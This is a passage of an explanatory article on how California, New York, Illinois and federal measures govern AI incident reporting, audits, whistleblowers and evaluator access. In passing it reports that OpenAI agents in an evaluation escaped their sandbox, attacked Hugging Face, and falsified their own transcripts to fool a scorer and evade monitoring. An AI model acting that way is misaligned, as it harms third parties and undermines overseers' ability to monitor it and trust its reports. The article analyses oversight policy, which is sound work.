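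Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The agents' attack on Hugging Face sounds like an obvious example. But at a hearing on August 10, an official from the office, Jonathan Snow, said that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), four kinds of incident count:

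- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

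The first and third don't apply because nobody died or was hurt, and no one has reported damage on the scale of the second. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only in a test designed to bring deception out, whereas ExploitGym tested hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

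A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack was reportable as deception, because the agents subverted OpenAI's monitoring when they falsified their own transcripts. The agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer, however, and the lawyer would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before the investigators reported the tampering later in August.

Lawmakers chose the high threshold deliberately. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late changes limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The state therefore learns about injuries but not necessarily about near misses, which would be more useful for preventing future injuries. California's Attorney General has opened his own investigation, and OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53. They had opposed its predecessor,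 SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives outside evaluators no new access. The state amended it in March to follow California's law closely, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours. The final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

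Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act, which mostly means writing an adequate framework and following it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking. The auditor can demand the logs and confirm that the tests took place. But the Act has no provision for running the model, so the auditor may have no right to repeat the tests with better tools. A company that promises less will also find it easier to pass.

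The audit could be more thorough because the section of the Act it covers also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows only "necessary" redactions. On a plain reading, the auditor must therefore check whether the evidence supports the company's public claims and whether its redactions were justified. An auditor with that job could have caught the problems METR found in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, and would not have needed an invitation to do so.

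The company still controls what happens to the report. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it also sends the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. But lawmakers exempted any full copies the state holds from its freedom of information law, so they must have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. The Act doesn't give auditors a right to publish a statement about the redactions. If an auditor writes that the redactions went too far, the company might redact that as well if it can claim a permitted reason.

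To prevent leaks, a company may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These rules are reasonable for model weights, but they make logs hard to analyze. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could hardly have matched messages to transcripts from memory.

The Act also bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so Accenture's joint investment plans with Anthropic, or even METR's free tokens, might count as one.

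### Can a non-disclosure agreement silence an employee?

California limits these agreements. Under its Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, a developer can't use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting information, or punish one for reporting it, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

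External evaluators are not on that list. An engineer who learned that their company had lied about a safeguard could tell the Attorney General despite a non-disclosure agreement, but this section of the law wouldn't protect the engineer for telling METR. A company's written permission to talk to evaluators therefore matters more, especially after October's dismissals at OpenAI.

The protection also covers few people. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovers a problem has only the state's general whistleblower rights. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill late in the process, so embedded evaluators, who work for other organizations, probably aren't covered either.

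San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that SB 53 protects reports about only four types of incident, three of which require an injury or death. But the law also protects employees who report any violation of it, such as a misleading risk statement. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

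Illinois has broadly similar protections and New York has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's protections are wider. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors as well as employees, and it overrides non-disclosure agreements when someone reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. An embedded evaluator in Dublin might therefore have legal protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

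### Washington's accord and the pending bills

The US government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 its testing centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The framework that the White House reviewed with companies in August is also voluntary. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would know the details. Outsiders can't tell what the government may see or what happens if a company refuses.

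The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public. President Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

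The board committee is the accord's most useful idea, because it lets an auditor reach directors without going through the executives whose work is under review. But the findings could stay inside the company. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. At those meetings, they may yet agree on what auditors should see.

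Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none was law as of December 4. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when and how the government would look:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form, so evaluators would have no federal standard against which to fail a model.
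- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would share the main strength of drug approval, which gives companies a reason to hand over evidence, but approval alone wouldn't reach models that a company never releases.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be in a better position to find problems with internal models, and the company couldn't simply end the arrangement. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

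The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce all three again. None would override stronger state laws.

### Should evaluators have a legal right of access?

The argument for a legal right of access is that companies granting access voluntarily tend to withhold what they would be most uncomfortable having examined. OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its response from the scope of the Hugging Face investigators' work. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that this left open what OpenAI knew and when. Companies that invite no outside evaluators are a bigger concern, and only a legal duty would make them grant access.

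Cost is the weakest objection. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic audit is $600,000, about 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company these state laws cover. Even a $5 million audit would cost that company 1% of its revenue. Engineers would also spend time answering questions, but large companies already accept similar demands on staff time in financial audits.

Leaks are a more serious worry, since a legal right of access would bring in people the company didn't choose. There is little evidence so far that evaluators leak secrets, and on-site work reduces the risk. Giving the right to anyone who calls themselves an evaluator would still be unwise. A public body could accredit a small number of evaluators and punish those who break confidentiality, as American drug law does.

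A shortage of qualified people could do more to undermine a new right. Even METR has only 27 technical staff. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. If it doesn't, companies may hire firms that can check paperwork but can't recognise a badly designed test, and the public will be reassured without good reason. This risk is a reason to phase audits in, starting with the few companies whose models are most capable.

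Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly. Within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, AI agents carried out a major attack that its definition of an incident did not cover. A legal right to see a model's chain of thought would become outdated in the same way. Broader terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonably necessary" should last longer, but companies and evaluators will disagree about what those terms mean.

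Someone therefore has to settle these disputes over access quickly. Illinois leaves them to the ordinary courts, where a lawsuit over missing logs would outlast a ten-day test by months or years. A law could instead give a regulator, say, three working days to rule on a refused request, and bar the company from releasing the model until it complies or wins.
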